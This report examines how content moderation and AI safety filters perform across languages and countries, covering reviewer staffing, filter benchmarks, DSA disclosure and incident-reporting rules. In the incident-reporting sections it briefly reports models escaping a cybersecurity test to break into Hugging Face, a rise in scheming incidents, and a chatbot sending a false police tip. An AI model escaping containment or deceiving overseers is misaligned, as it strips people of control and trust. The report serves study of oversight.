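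The moderators that the platform reported would have prevented an average of 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Engagement would have fallen meaningfully in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were "effectively unmoderated". About 1,000 moderators would have prevented most of the engagement in German, but Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many because it has more content and the software was worse at ranking it.

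Tonneau and colleagues assumed a slower review process than platforms probably use, so real teams might need fewer people. They estimated that preventing 80% of the engagement would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English alone and 7.9% for all eight languages in the study.

Twitter's actual removals did not match the simulation. Five months after the tweets appeared, only about 20% of the hateful ones had been removed, barely more than for other tweets. The researchers found no clear relationship between removal and language, though they could have detected only large differences. Even so, English speakers seem to have gained little from having most of the moderators. The simulation shows what reviewers could achieve if a company directed them to the worst posts, and this evidence suggests Twitter wasn't doing that in any language.

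### Myanmar, and what fluency does not supply

Facebook in Myanmar is the best-known case of a company with too few reviewers who could read its users' language. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese in early 2015, although millions of people in Myanmar used the site. Hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, spread widely on the site. In 2017 a military campaign drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Facebook admitted in November 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. By then it had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers.

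Nobody knows how much of the violence a larger team would have prevented. Two people could not read the posts of millions of users, and some of the posts required more than the ability to read Burmese. The military secretly ran pages that appeared to be about entertainment and beauty. To recognise them as propaganda, a reviewer needed to know the country's politics and have time to investigate who ran them.

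The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) studied what reviewers of Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua need besides fluency. Elswah and colleagues interviewed moderators, users, language activists and company staff, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users. They found a mismatch of dialects, which would not show in a staffing table because 50 Arabic speakers are counted the same way whether or not any of them easily follows Moroccan or Algerian Arabic.

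People also write in ways that are hard for outsiders to follow. For the Tamil part of the project, the researchers surveyed 147 users in India and Sri Lanka and interviewed 17 people. Tech Policy Press' *Lost in Translation* describes how Tamil speakers get around moderation. A reviewer with textbook Tamil could easily miss an altered spelling or a coded insult. A reviewer from Chennai might understand every word of a Sri Lankan post without knowing the local dispute behind it.

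*Think Outside the Data* (2025), based on interviews with 22 AI experts about the same four languages, points to another difficulty, which is that people often mix languages in a single message. A post in Tamil and English needs a reviewer who reads both, but a company that sorts cases by language may send it to someone who reads only one. Official counts of moderators list each language separately, so they don't show how many moderators can review mixed-language posts.

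Local knowledge matters even more in wartime. Tech Policy Press' *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* describes a project in which seven people spent four months labelling hateful posts about the war in northern Ethiopia. They included journalists, campaigners and former moderators, and the researchers wrote them a detailed guide based on X's rules. A moderation company that hires on a language test alone would not have this guide, and its moderators would often lack the same background.

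Most of this evidence comes from interviews, surveys and small groups of experts. It shows what knowledge reviewers lack, but not how many mistakes result. The most useful local knowledge would also be somewhat different for a chatbot company. A reviewer reading a distressed user's conversation needs to recognise how people in the user's region talk indirectly about suicide, and to know what help is available there. Party politics will matter less in most of these cases.

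### What AI companies disclose

OpenAI's EU report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom versions of the chatbot, a developer forum and the Sora video generator. In the cover letter, OpenAI says that human oversight supplements its automated systems, but it doesn't give the number of reviewers or their languages. OpenAI filed the official figures in separate spreadsheets under Articles 15 and 24 of the Digital Services Act. Those articles don't require a count of reviewers by language.

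The rules become stricter for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million such users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) quotes Article 42, which requires these companies to report the people they dedicate to moderation, "broken down by each applicable official language of the Member States", along with their qualifications, linguistic expertise and training.

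The end-of-December deadline covers the general duties, such as assessing the risks that ChatGPT poses. The first expanded report is due later, at the end of February 2027, because the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency* gives companies six months from designation.

It is uncertain how much that report will reveal. The Commission's guidance applies the extra reporting duties to search engines as well as platforms, but the paragraph of Article 42 on moderation staff names only platforms, so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't have to give the breakdown. It is also unsettled how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* focuses on the search function, whereas Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes a duty to assess risks from ChatGPT and its related systems. On a narrow reading, OpenAI might leave out the people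 who review conversations about self-harm or violence because their work has little to do with search.

Even a full breakdown of reviewers by language would cover only the EU's 24 official languages. These exclude Arabic, Turkish and Russian, which millions of people in the EU speak, as well as Amharic and Tamil. The breakdown also wouldn't show when reviewers work.

Google, Meta and X publish moderator counts because they run large social platforms. The counts cover YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and X, and don't show whether any of those moderators also read conversations with the companies' chatbots (Gemini, Meta AI and Grok) or whether a separate team does. A chatbot with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU doesn't have to publish a breakdown by language.

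### Private conversations and machine translation

Social media staffing ratios may be a poor guide to how many reviewers a chatbot needs in each language. One public post can reach millions of people and start a riot, while most chatbot conversations affect one user. Companies also have good privacy reasons to let staff read as few conversations as possible. A chatbot company may therefore need far fewer moderators per million messages than X does.

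However, a smaller caseload doesn't remove the queueing problem. A team that reads only the most serious conversations may get a few Danish cases a week. That is too little work for a full-time reviewer, but the team still needs someone who reads Danish when a case arrives. Conversations also take longer to review than posts. Many posts take a moderator only seconds to judge, whereas a conversation about suicide may run to hundreds of messages, with the important remark somewhere in the middle. Nobody else is likely to correct a reviewer's misreading, because no other user sees the conversation.

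Machine translation can avoid this by turning the separate queues back into a shared one, but the gain depends on how quickly reviewers can check the translations. If checking adds three minutes to each 15-minute case, the average wait with four reviewers rises from 8 minutes to 35. If it adds four minutes, the reviewers are busy 95% of the time and the wait is about 85 minutes, nearly twice as long as with separate queues. Adding a fifth reviewer would keep the average wait to about 5 minutes at 18 minutes a case, and separate queues would need eight reviewers to do better.

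Mistranslation is a greater risk than delay. In its 2018 investigation, Reuters found that Facebook's tool had translated a Burmese post calling for the killing of Muslims as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". A reviewer who relied on that translation would have had no reason to look further. Translation software has improved a great deal since then, and language models can also explain slang or flag ambiguous phrases. But machine translation is still likely to be weakest in the languages with the least training text, which are also the languages in which companies have the fewest readers who could correct it.

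An accurate translation can still leave out something important. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* asked people whether posts broke Facebook's rules, using Mandarin originals and English translations. English-speaking reviewers judged the harmfulness of the translated posts differently from native Mandarin speakers. This kind of survey can't separate mistranslation from cultural differences, but in either case the decision a user gets depends on who reads the post.

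A company can use different methods for different cases. Translation is good enough for spam and obvious abuse, and it lets someone respond at 3 a.m. to a message that clearly describes an emergency. When a serious case remains unclear after translation, the company can call a fluent reader from a list it keeps, and the first reviewer can take any urgent protective step before that reader answers.

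The company would also need to check what reviewers miss when they rely on translation. For each language, it could pay a fluent reader to recheck 100 randomly chosen cases that reviewers closed after reading a translation. At 15 minutes per case, this takes 25 hours per language. If the reader finds no wrongly closed cases, the company can be fairly confident that the true share of wrongly closed cases is below 3%. If the reader finds ten, the company has good reason to hire someone who reads the language.

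## How well automated filters work outside English

Fluent reviewers can help only with conversations that reach them, and in a large product filters select most of those. Suppose a filter's recall, the share of harmful conversations it catches, is 90% in English and 60% in Amharic. If both languages have the same number of harmful conversations, the filter will miss four times as many in Amharic. But reviewers will see only 60 in Amharic for every 90 in English, so Amharic will look safer in the company's counts unless someone has measured recall in each language.

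Since OpenAI's moderation page gives no error rates, the best evidence comes from researchers who test filters that anyone can download or use online. Companies may have better filters that they don't release.

### How a filter learns

Developers train a filter on examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. The filter gives each example a score, and training adjusts it until harmful examples mostly score higher than harmless ones. The developers then set a threshold, and the filter flags everything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false alarm rate.

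A filter trained on harmful and harmless examples learns any pattern that separates the two, including accidental ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a filter for 46 languages, describes an early version for which the developers had translated only the harmful examples. The filter learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Adding harmless examples in every language reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

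Such accidents are more likely when examples are scarce, and examples in low-resource languages have become harder to collect. According to *Think Outside the Data*, Meta, X and Reddit have blocked the tools many filter builders relied on to gather posts. A Swahili specialist described how the words people used to stir up hatred changed between Kenya's 2007 and 2022 elections, so old posts are a poor substitute for recent ones.

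A language's structure also affects how well filters work. Software splits text into fragments before a filter processes it, and developers usually choose the list of fragments from text that is mostly English. A common English word is often a single fragment. In Tamil and Quechua, one root can form thousands of long words, so a single word may be split into many fragments, in a combination that appeared rarely or never in the filter's training data. Some systems also strip the endings from words. In one case, this turned a Tamil word common in sexual harassment into a word meaning "sprout", and the models failed to detect it.

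Dialects and mixed languages cause further errors. The collection tools often misidentified non-English posts in Latin letters as English, so those posts were missing from the training data. Kenyan researchers found that Google Translate recognised outdated forms of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English, but not current ones. Tanzanians complained that it favoured Kenyan usage over their own Swahili.

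Many developers fill gaps in other languages by translating English examples. The filter then learns about the harms that English speakers write about, and how they write about them, but the examples can omit local ethnic disputes or insults. Translation also introduces errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that one model refused, in Swahili, to translate a passage, and the refusal ended up in the data as an example of harmless text. More than a quarter of another model's Yoruba output was repetition.

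HaloGuard's developers used a second model to check that translated requests were still harmful. In an Amharic trial, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate. The developers sensibly switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so some of the languages with the least data also get the least checking.

Another approach is to train a filter on a few large languages and rely on similarities between languages to cover the rest, which saves a great deal of labelling. *CREST* (2025) presents a filter that covers 100 languages after training on 13. This approach probably works best for harms that people express in much the same way everywhere, and worst for local slurs with no counterpart in the training languages.

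### Translating first or classifying the original

A company without a good filter for a language can translate each message into English and use an English filter, or it can apply a multilingual filter to the original. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta and two universities compared these designs on posts and comments in 17 languages, using text that people had labelled as toxic or not. They measured how reliably each system scored toxic text above harmless text. The test sets ranged from 500 examples in Hebrew to 21,000 in Portuguese.

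Translating text before filtering gave better results in 13 of 16 languages than using a filter that had not been trained on similar text in the original language. This comparison slightly favored translation, because the researchers picked the best result for each design and translation had more combinations of translator and filter to pick from. When both designs used the same filter, translation still did better in 12 of the 16 languages. Where a filter trained on similar text in the same language was available, translation did better in only three of seven languages.

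Translation therefore looks like a good default, but its advantage shrank as translation quality fell, so it helps least in low-resource languages.

Some translation errors leave nothing for the English filter to detect. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* gives an example from a leaked Facebook document, in which Google Translate had turned a Mandarin insult meaning "you go die" into "Monkey". *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) adds that such errors are especially likely with dialects, mixed languages and complex word forms, and that translation can also make harmless text look toxic.

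General-purpose language models also sometimes refuse to translate toxic text, and an English filter might then score the refusal as harmless. Extra training in translation reduced refusals in every language the Meta team tested, but it sometimes made detection less accurate in low-resource languages.

A company could also run both designs and flag a message if either one does. If each misses 40% of harmful messages and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 16%. In practice the mistakes will overlap, so the gain will be smaller. False alarms also add up, since two systems that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless messages could together flag almost 10%.

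### Results for African and other languages

Most tests report an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A filter with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 72%, and so does one with 60% precision and 90% recall. The score is convenient for ranking filters, but it doesn't show whether a filter misses harm or flags too much.

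In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in English and ten African languages. They started with questions written by health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries. Models wrote safety rules for each question, along with conversations that obeyed or broke those rules. The 15 tested models had to identify the conversations that broke the rules. The African-language part has 2,307 test items.

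| Model | Rules and conversation in English | Rules in English, conversation in an African language | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4% | 83.1% | 80.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| PolyGuard | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2% | 44.5% | 37.6% |

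The figures are F1 scores. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a filter that applies rules supplied by its user. The larger version scored lower than the smaller one in every column. DeepSeek-3.1 is a general-purpose model. For most models in the table, keeping the rules in English worked better than translating them, and doing so costs a company nothing.

Error rates also differed a lot among the African languages. With everything translated, the models misjudged 24% of conversations in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The Nyanja figure is uncertain because it comes from only 39 conversations. Google Translate produced all the African-language text, and native speakers checked samples in just four languages, so part of the gap with English may be due to bad translations in the test.

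*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used more human checking. Its test has about 1,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Wolof and isiZulu, and English versions of them. Three native speakers labelled every prompt as safe or unsafe. Nearly half of the specialised filters had an F1 score of 53.1% or less. About half of the prompts were harmful by design, so random guessing would score about 50%.

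Among the weak filters, Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while most of the others tended to flag harmless prompts. A company using either of the first two would miss many harmful prompts, and its reviewers would see few cases. If its filter flagged harmless prompts instead, its reviewers would soon notice the problem.

Subtle wording also lowers recall, the share of harmful requests a filter catches. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 existing filters in 13 language settings, nearly all of them widely spoken languages such as Arabic, French, Japanese and Turkish. Models wrote the test text directly in each language instead of translating it. On plainly worded requests, the filter PolyGuard-Qwen caught 67% of harmful ones and wrongly flagged 22% of harmless ones. On subtler requests, those rates fell to 21% and 2%. The recall of Qwen3Guard's largest version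 fell from 44% to 4%.

OpenAI's moderation filter caught about 1% of even the plain requests. This figure overstates the filter's weakness, because the test is based on AI regulations and includes breaches of duties that a general filter isn't built to detect. On six older multilingual tests, the filter averaged an F1 of 57%. The newer test's labels are also less certain than AfriGuard's. Zhao and colleagues kept an example when at least four of five language models agreed on it, and people who later checked a sample agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time.

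### Harmless messages flagged by mistake

A filter can achieve high recall in a language by flagging most of what people write. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports both false-positive and false-negative rates for two versions of its filter, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Language group | Small: harm missed | Small: harmless flagged | Larger: harm missed | Larger: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
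| English | 0.3% | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Arabic, Persian, Urdu | 2.0% | 22.9% | 2.6% | 17.8% |
| European languages, Turkish and Hebrew | 1.0% | 16.2% | 1.3% | 12.7% |
| South Asian (e.g. Hindi, Tamil) | 5.8% | 68.5% | 9.3% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian (e.g. Thai, Burmese) | 8.7% | 62.7% | 12.0% | 52.6% |

In the South Asian languages, the small version catches about 94% of harmful prompts but also flags more than two-thirds of harmless ones. The table has no row for African languages, although the filter was trained on seven of them.

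The report attributes the higher rate of flagged harmless prompts in these two language groups to the smaller share of harmful examples in their training data (28.7% and 30.1%, compared with 45.4% for English). That can't be the whole explanation, because the share for Chinese, Japanese and Korean was even lower, at 25.4%, yet the filter flagged hardly more harmless prompts in those languages than in English.

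If 100 of 10,000 conversations were harmful, the small version of the filter would flag about 2,290 at its English rates, and reviewers would open 23 for each harmful one they found. At its South Asian rates, it would flag about 6,880, and they would open 73. These rates come from tests with many harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, so real conversations would produce fewer false alarms. In standard English tests, the same version wrongly flagged only 4.3% of harmless prompts. Still, a company with few Tamil readers can't give them three times as much to read per case, so it would probably raise the threshold for flagging Tamil conversations. That would shorten the queue, but the filter would miss more harmful conversations.

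Elswah and colleagues found that users were increasingly worried about wrongful removal of their posts, particularly in Tamil and Quechua. Speakers of these languages were also more likely to believe that companies wanted to silence them. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* cites an older internal Facebook document that put the error rate of the company's filters for terrorist content in Arabic at 77% in the Middle East and North Africa. In one case, Facebook flagged an Egyptian broadcaster's criticism of a cleric as promoting terrorism.

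On a chatbot, a false alarm may mean a blocked answer, a warning or a suspended account. The person affected could be a nurse asking about overdoses or someone seeking help for self-harm. People who are wrongly blocked may also be less willing to report real problems, so the company gets fewer reports from users in the languages where its filter is weakest. This is a guess, but it fits what Tamil and Quechua speakers said about their trust in the platforms.

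### Language models as judges

Companies also use general-purpose language models as judges to decide whether a conversation is harmful. Researchers check these judges by comparing their labels with people's.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety institutes and offices from several countries and the EU. They tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using over 6,000 newly translated prompts. A judge model and human annotators both assessed the answers, and they disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%).

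The order is surprising because Japanese and Mandarin have plenty of training data, while Swahili has much less and stayed at 5% or below. The most common cause was that the judge often accepted harmful answers because they began with a warning, which isn't really a language problem. Most languages had few annotators, so some of the variation between languages may come from how strict those annotators were. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the institutes used two judge models instead of one in a later joint test of AI agents.

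Other studies report kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two raters agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 answers in South Asian languages, and the average kappa between them and GPT-4o was 0.63. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a study in which kappa was only 0.31 when models scored answers one at a time, with even lower agreement in Bengali and Odia. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the models chose the better of two answers, but that is little help to a monitoring system, which has to judge one conversation at a time.

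A newer judge, GPT-5.2, did better. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two human evaluators on 300 answers in ten languages and found a kappa of 0.80 to 0.83. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but the evaluators relied on Google Translate for the other foreign languages, so they may have missed subtleties themselves. The judging task was also fairly easy, because it is usually obvious whether a model has refused a dangerous request.

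### Whether large models have closed the gap

Optimists argue that the largest models now read most languages well enough, and that weak results come from small or outdated filters. AfriGuard gives this view considerable support. Closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally did well at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in the ten African languages. They flagged safe prompts and missed unsafe ones far less often than the specialised filters did. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was an exception, scoring about 15 points lower in these languages than in English.

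Azime and colleagues also tested how some models respond to safe and unsafe prompts. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how well each answer handled safety and risk.

| Model | African languages | English | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7% | 98.8% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7% | 87.8% | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5% | 87.5% | 19.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3% | 82.2% | 35.9 |
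| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0% | 78.0% | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2% | 76.0% | 43.8 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's result may be slightly inflated, since the judge belongs to the same family and earlier research has found that judges can favour related models. Even so, the gap has nearly disappeared for the best model and is still very large for small ones. Newer models don't always have smaller gaps. Qwen3.5 4B, released in 2026, has about as wide a gap as Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024.

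Some of the apparent safety in low-resource languages is accidental. Azime and colleagues found many cases in which a model failed to help with a harmful request only because its answer was garbled or incomplete. A company that counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal will overestimate how safe its product is in those languages, and may not discover the error until the model gets better at a language such as Wolof.

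Zhang and colleagues found that the usual pattern can reverse. They tested 61 configurations of models from five families, and 22 gave unsafe answers more often in English than in low-resource languages. These included every configuration of Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. GPT and most Claude configurations were safer in English. Counting configurations overstates how common the reversal is, because far fewer models were tested, each at several settings. The study measured the models' own refusals, not the filters that monitor them.

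The gap is therefore shrinking, but a company benefits only if it uses a capable model to monitor conversations. Running a large model on every message is expensive, so HaloGuard has a small version meant to check every message quickly and a larger one available for uncertain cases. A harmful message in Burmese would never reach the larger version if the small one confidently scored it as safe.

Local training data may be a cheaper solution. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a fairly small open model adapted to African languages, scored 90.6% on AfriGuard's safe-or-unsafe test. Azime and colleagues trained another small model, Tiny Aya Earth, on their own example prompts and answers, and its average score in the African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. The test prompts came from the same process as the training examples, so the gain on real conversations would probably be smaller. But the dataset has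 fewer than 1,000 human-checked training prompts per language, and any large AI company could afford to commission that many.

None of these results covers the languages in the worst position. Abdullahi and colleagues had planned to include an eleventh African language, Tumbuka, but had to drop it because the machine translations were so bad. On a quality scale of 0 to 100, the translated conversations averaged 0.38 and the translated rules scored zero. For a language like Tumbuka, machine-translating English examples won't produce a usable filter or even a usable test, so speakers would have to write and label the examples themselves.

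## How coverage differs by country

Two people who speak the same language can get very different protection depending on where they live. A reviewer who reads Portuguese can understand a frightening conversation from Lisbon or Maputo, but to act on it, the reviewer also needs to know whom to call there and which authority, if any, the company has to tell. If the company misses the conversation, what happens next depends on whether a local journalist, regulator or campaign group is paying attention.

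### Legal duties to report incidents

The table sets out the main reporting duties as of December 2026. *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces the text of the first duty, and Sidhu and colleagues summarise the definitions used in California and New York.

| Rule | What counts | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority or the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
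| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Serious incidents; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the code |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if life is in imminent danger |
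| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same as in California | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | 72 hours |

A provider is the company that puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name. High-risk systems are those used for listed purposes, such as recruitment, education and policing, or as safety components in regulated products.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably doesn't bind anyone yet. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amendment didn't change the start date of Article 73, and dates it doesn't address stay as they were, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Providers of high-risk systems therefore have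 a duty to report, but no rule in force determines which systems are high-risk. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, gives December 2027 as the start for high-risk obligations in general, which seems the sensible date to plan for.

Even then, the duty will not apply to many systems. The Act will cover high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

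The amendment also changes which authority receives incident reports. Under the original Article 73, providers had to send every report to the authority in the country where the incident happened, which has seven days to take appropriate measures. Now a provider that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Office then informs the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If such a provider is represented in Dublin and has an incident in Poland, the AI Office informs the Irish authority. The new paragraph doesn't explicitly require anyone to tell the Polish authority, which is best placed to look for other victims.

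Some countries have been slow to set up an authority. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found in July 2026 that only a limited number, including Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, had told the Commission who their central contact was. The Commission's guidance on Article 73, due in August 2025, was still a draft.

A general chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system, so Article 55 matters more for ChatGPT and its rivals. It has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's reporting template and its assurance that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign, sets specific deadlines. Signatories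 have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, including harm to mental health.

The same event can be reportable in one place and not in another. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and that OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be. In California, loss of control is reportable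 only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurt nobody would have to qualify on another ground, such as the model deceiving its developer.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had adopted a duty to report AI incidents specifically. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) had counted both China and the EU as having such a duty. The two papers may differ on how specific to AI a rule has to be. By either count, probably no AI law requires a company whose chatbot harms someone in Kenya or Brazil to tell the government there.

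### When the deadlines start

These deadlines start only when the developer or provider learns of an incident, so an incident that nobody detects never triggers one. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours, as the governor's office described them in December 2025, start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The limits in Article 73 start when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

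Anthropic took 72 days to discover that Claude had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. If a rule requiring a report within 15 days of discovery had covered that incident, the company would have had until 87 days after the tip to report it.

Article 73 partly solves this, because its deadlines can also start when a deployer (an organisation that uses the system in its work) becomes aware of an incident. If a hospital in Tallinn noticed an incident, the 15 days could start before the developer had heard about it. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, so there is no deployer when someone talks to a chatbot at home.

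The EU and California set these limits in calendar days and New York sets its limits in hours, so weekends count towards all of them. The EU code uses business days for some paperwork, such as sending the AI Office a company's safety framework. Under the EU's general rules on time limits, however, a period that would end on a weekend or public holiday continues to the next working day, and a period of two days or more must include at least two working days. A company that learns on a Friday evening that its system has disrupted a power grid would therefore have until the end of Tuesday to report it. California's 24-hour limit, read literally, would run out on Saturday evening.

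A duty to look for incidents would do more for neglected countries than a shorter deadline. The AI Act and the code of practice both require some monitoring after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies how companies should analyse the data they collect. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems, and it could use this guidance to ask for recall in each language and incidents in each country. It seems to need this information, since it asked OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

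### Fewer incidents or fewer reports

Because companies and regulators publish few incident reports, researchers usually turn to public databases, which depend heavily on the news. Mengesha and colleagues warn that these databases capture only a fraction of harms. They contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. Volunteers also influence which incidents are included. The AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a leaderboard, according to Sidhu and colleagues, so a few keen ones could noticeably change which countries appear.

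Before a harm becomes a record, a journalist has to hear of it, an editor has to publish the story, and the database's maintainers have to find and understand the article. If each of these steps is half as likely in one country as in another, the first country will have an eighth as many records for the same amount of harm. Studies that use these databases, including the one of 480 incidents, have the same imbalance.

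The number of incidents recorded in a country is roughly the amount of use times the harm per use times the share of harms that somebody records. Suppose one country has 50 million users and 100 recorded incidents, or 2 per million users, and another has five million users and one incident, or 0.2 per million. The records alone don't show whether the product is ten times safer in the second country or people there are a tenth as likely to record a harm.

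Mengesha and colleagues tried to count conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts among American users, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each covering one case, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total. Six of the 12 concerned individuals and three were safety tests, so nearly all the cases must come from the other three, which described the problem more broadly. One of those three was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company that publishes such an estimate can make its record look thousands of times worse than that of a competitor that doesn't. The same could happen between countries if a company published estimates for only some of them.

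Researchers can sometimes tell a change in harm from a change in attention. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that monthly incidents of scheming and related behaviour on X rose 4.9-fold over their six-month study, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. More discussion therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole rise, though heavier use of AI agents might. A researcher comparing countries could similarly divide each country's recorded incidents by the amount of local news about AI.

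The severity of recorded harms can also help identify missing reports, because deaths are harder to overlook than lesser harms. If one country records 50 injuries for every death and another records two, the second is probably missing injuries, unless people there use the product very differently. This comparison works only where there are enough records. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, which is probably the right choice for many countries.

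### Crisis lines

When a user seems suicidal, most large chatbots suggest a helpline, and the right one depends on the country. In August 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT referred people in the US to 988, the national crisis line, people in the UK to Samaritans, and everyone else to findahelpline.com, an online directory. Anthropic has used a list from ThroughLine, the company behind that directory, which covers more than 170 countries.

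A directory can provide a helpline number, but the line may be closed at 3 a.m. or have no counsellor who speaks Tamil for a caller in Manchester. The chatbot may also pick the wrong country if it guesses from the user's internet connection, for instance when the user is travelling or using a VPN, which makes the connection appear to come from elsewhere. Asking the user is more reliable, but it adds a question when they may be in distress.

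California has a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which requires their operators to have a procedure for referring suicidal users to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made, but these figures won't show whether anyone at the crisis service answered. A company could check this cheaply by calling one helpline in each of 170 countries four times a year, at different hours and with the helplines' agreement. That would take 680 calls a year, or fewer than two a day.

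Where there is no good helpline, calling the emergency services can be a poor substitute, because attempted suicide is still a crime in a number of countries and the call could lead to an arrest. In August 2025 OpenAI said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are private. It did refer some threats against other people.

### Police referral and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

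Referring a threat to the police is harder when the user is in another country. A reviewer in San Francisco who dials 911 reaches San Francisco's emergency services, so the company needs a direct contact for the user's local police. It also needs to know where the user lives, but the account may contain little more than an email address, and the internet connection often indicates only a city or region.

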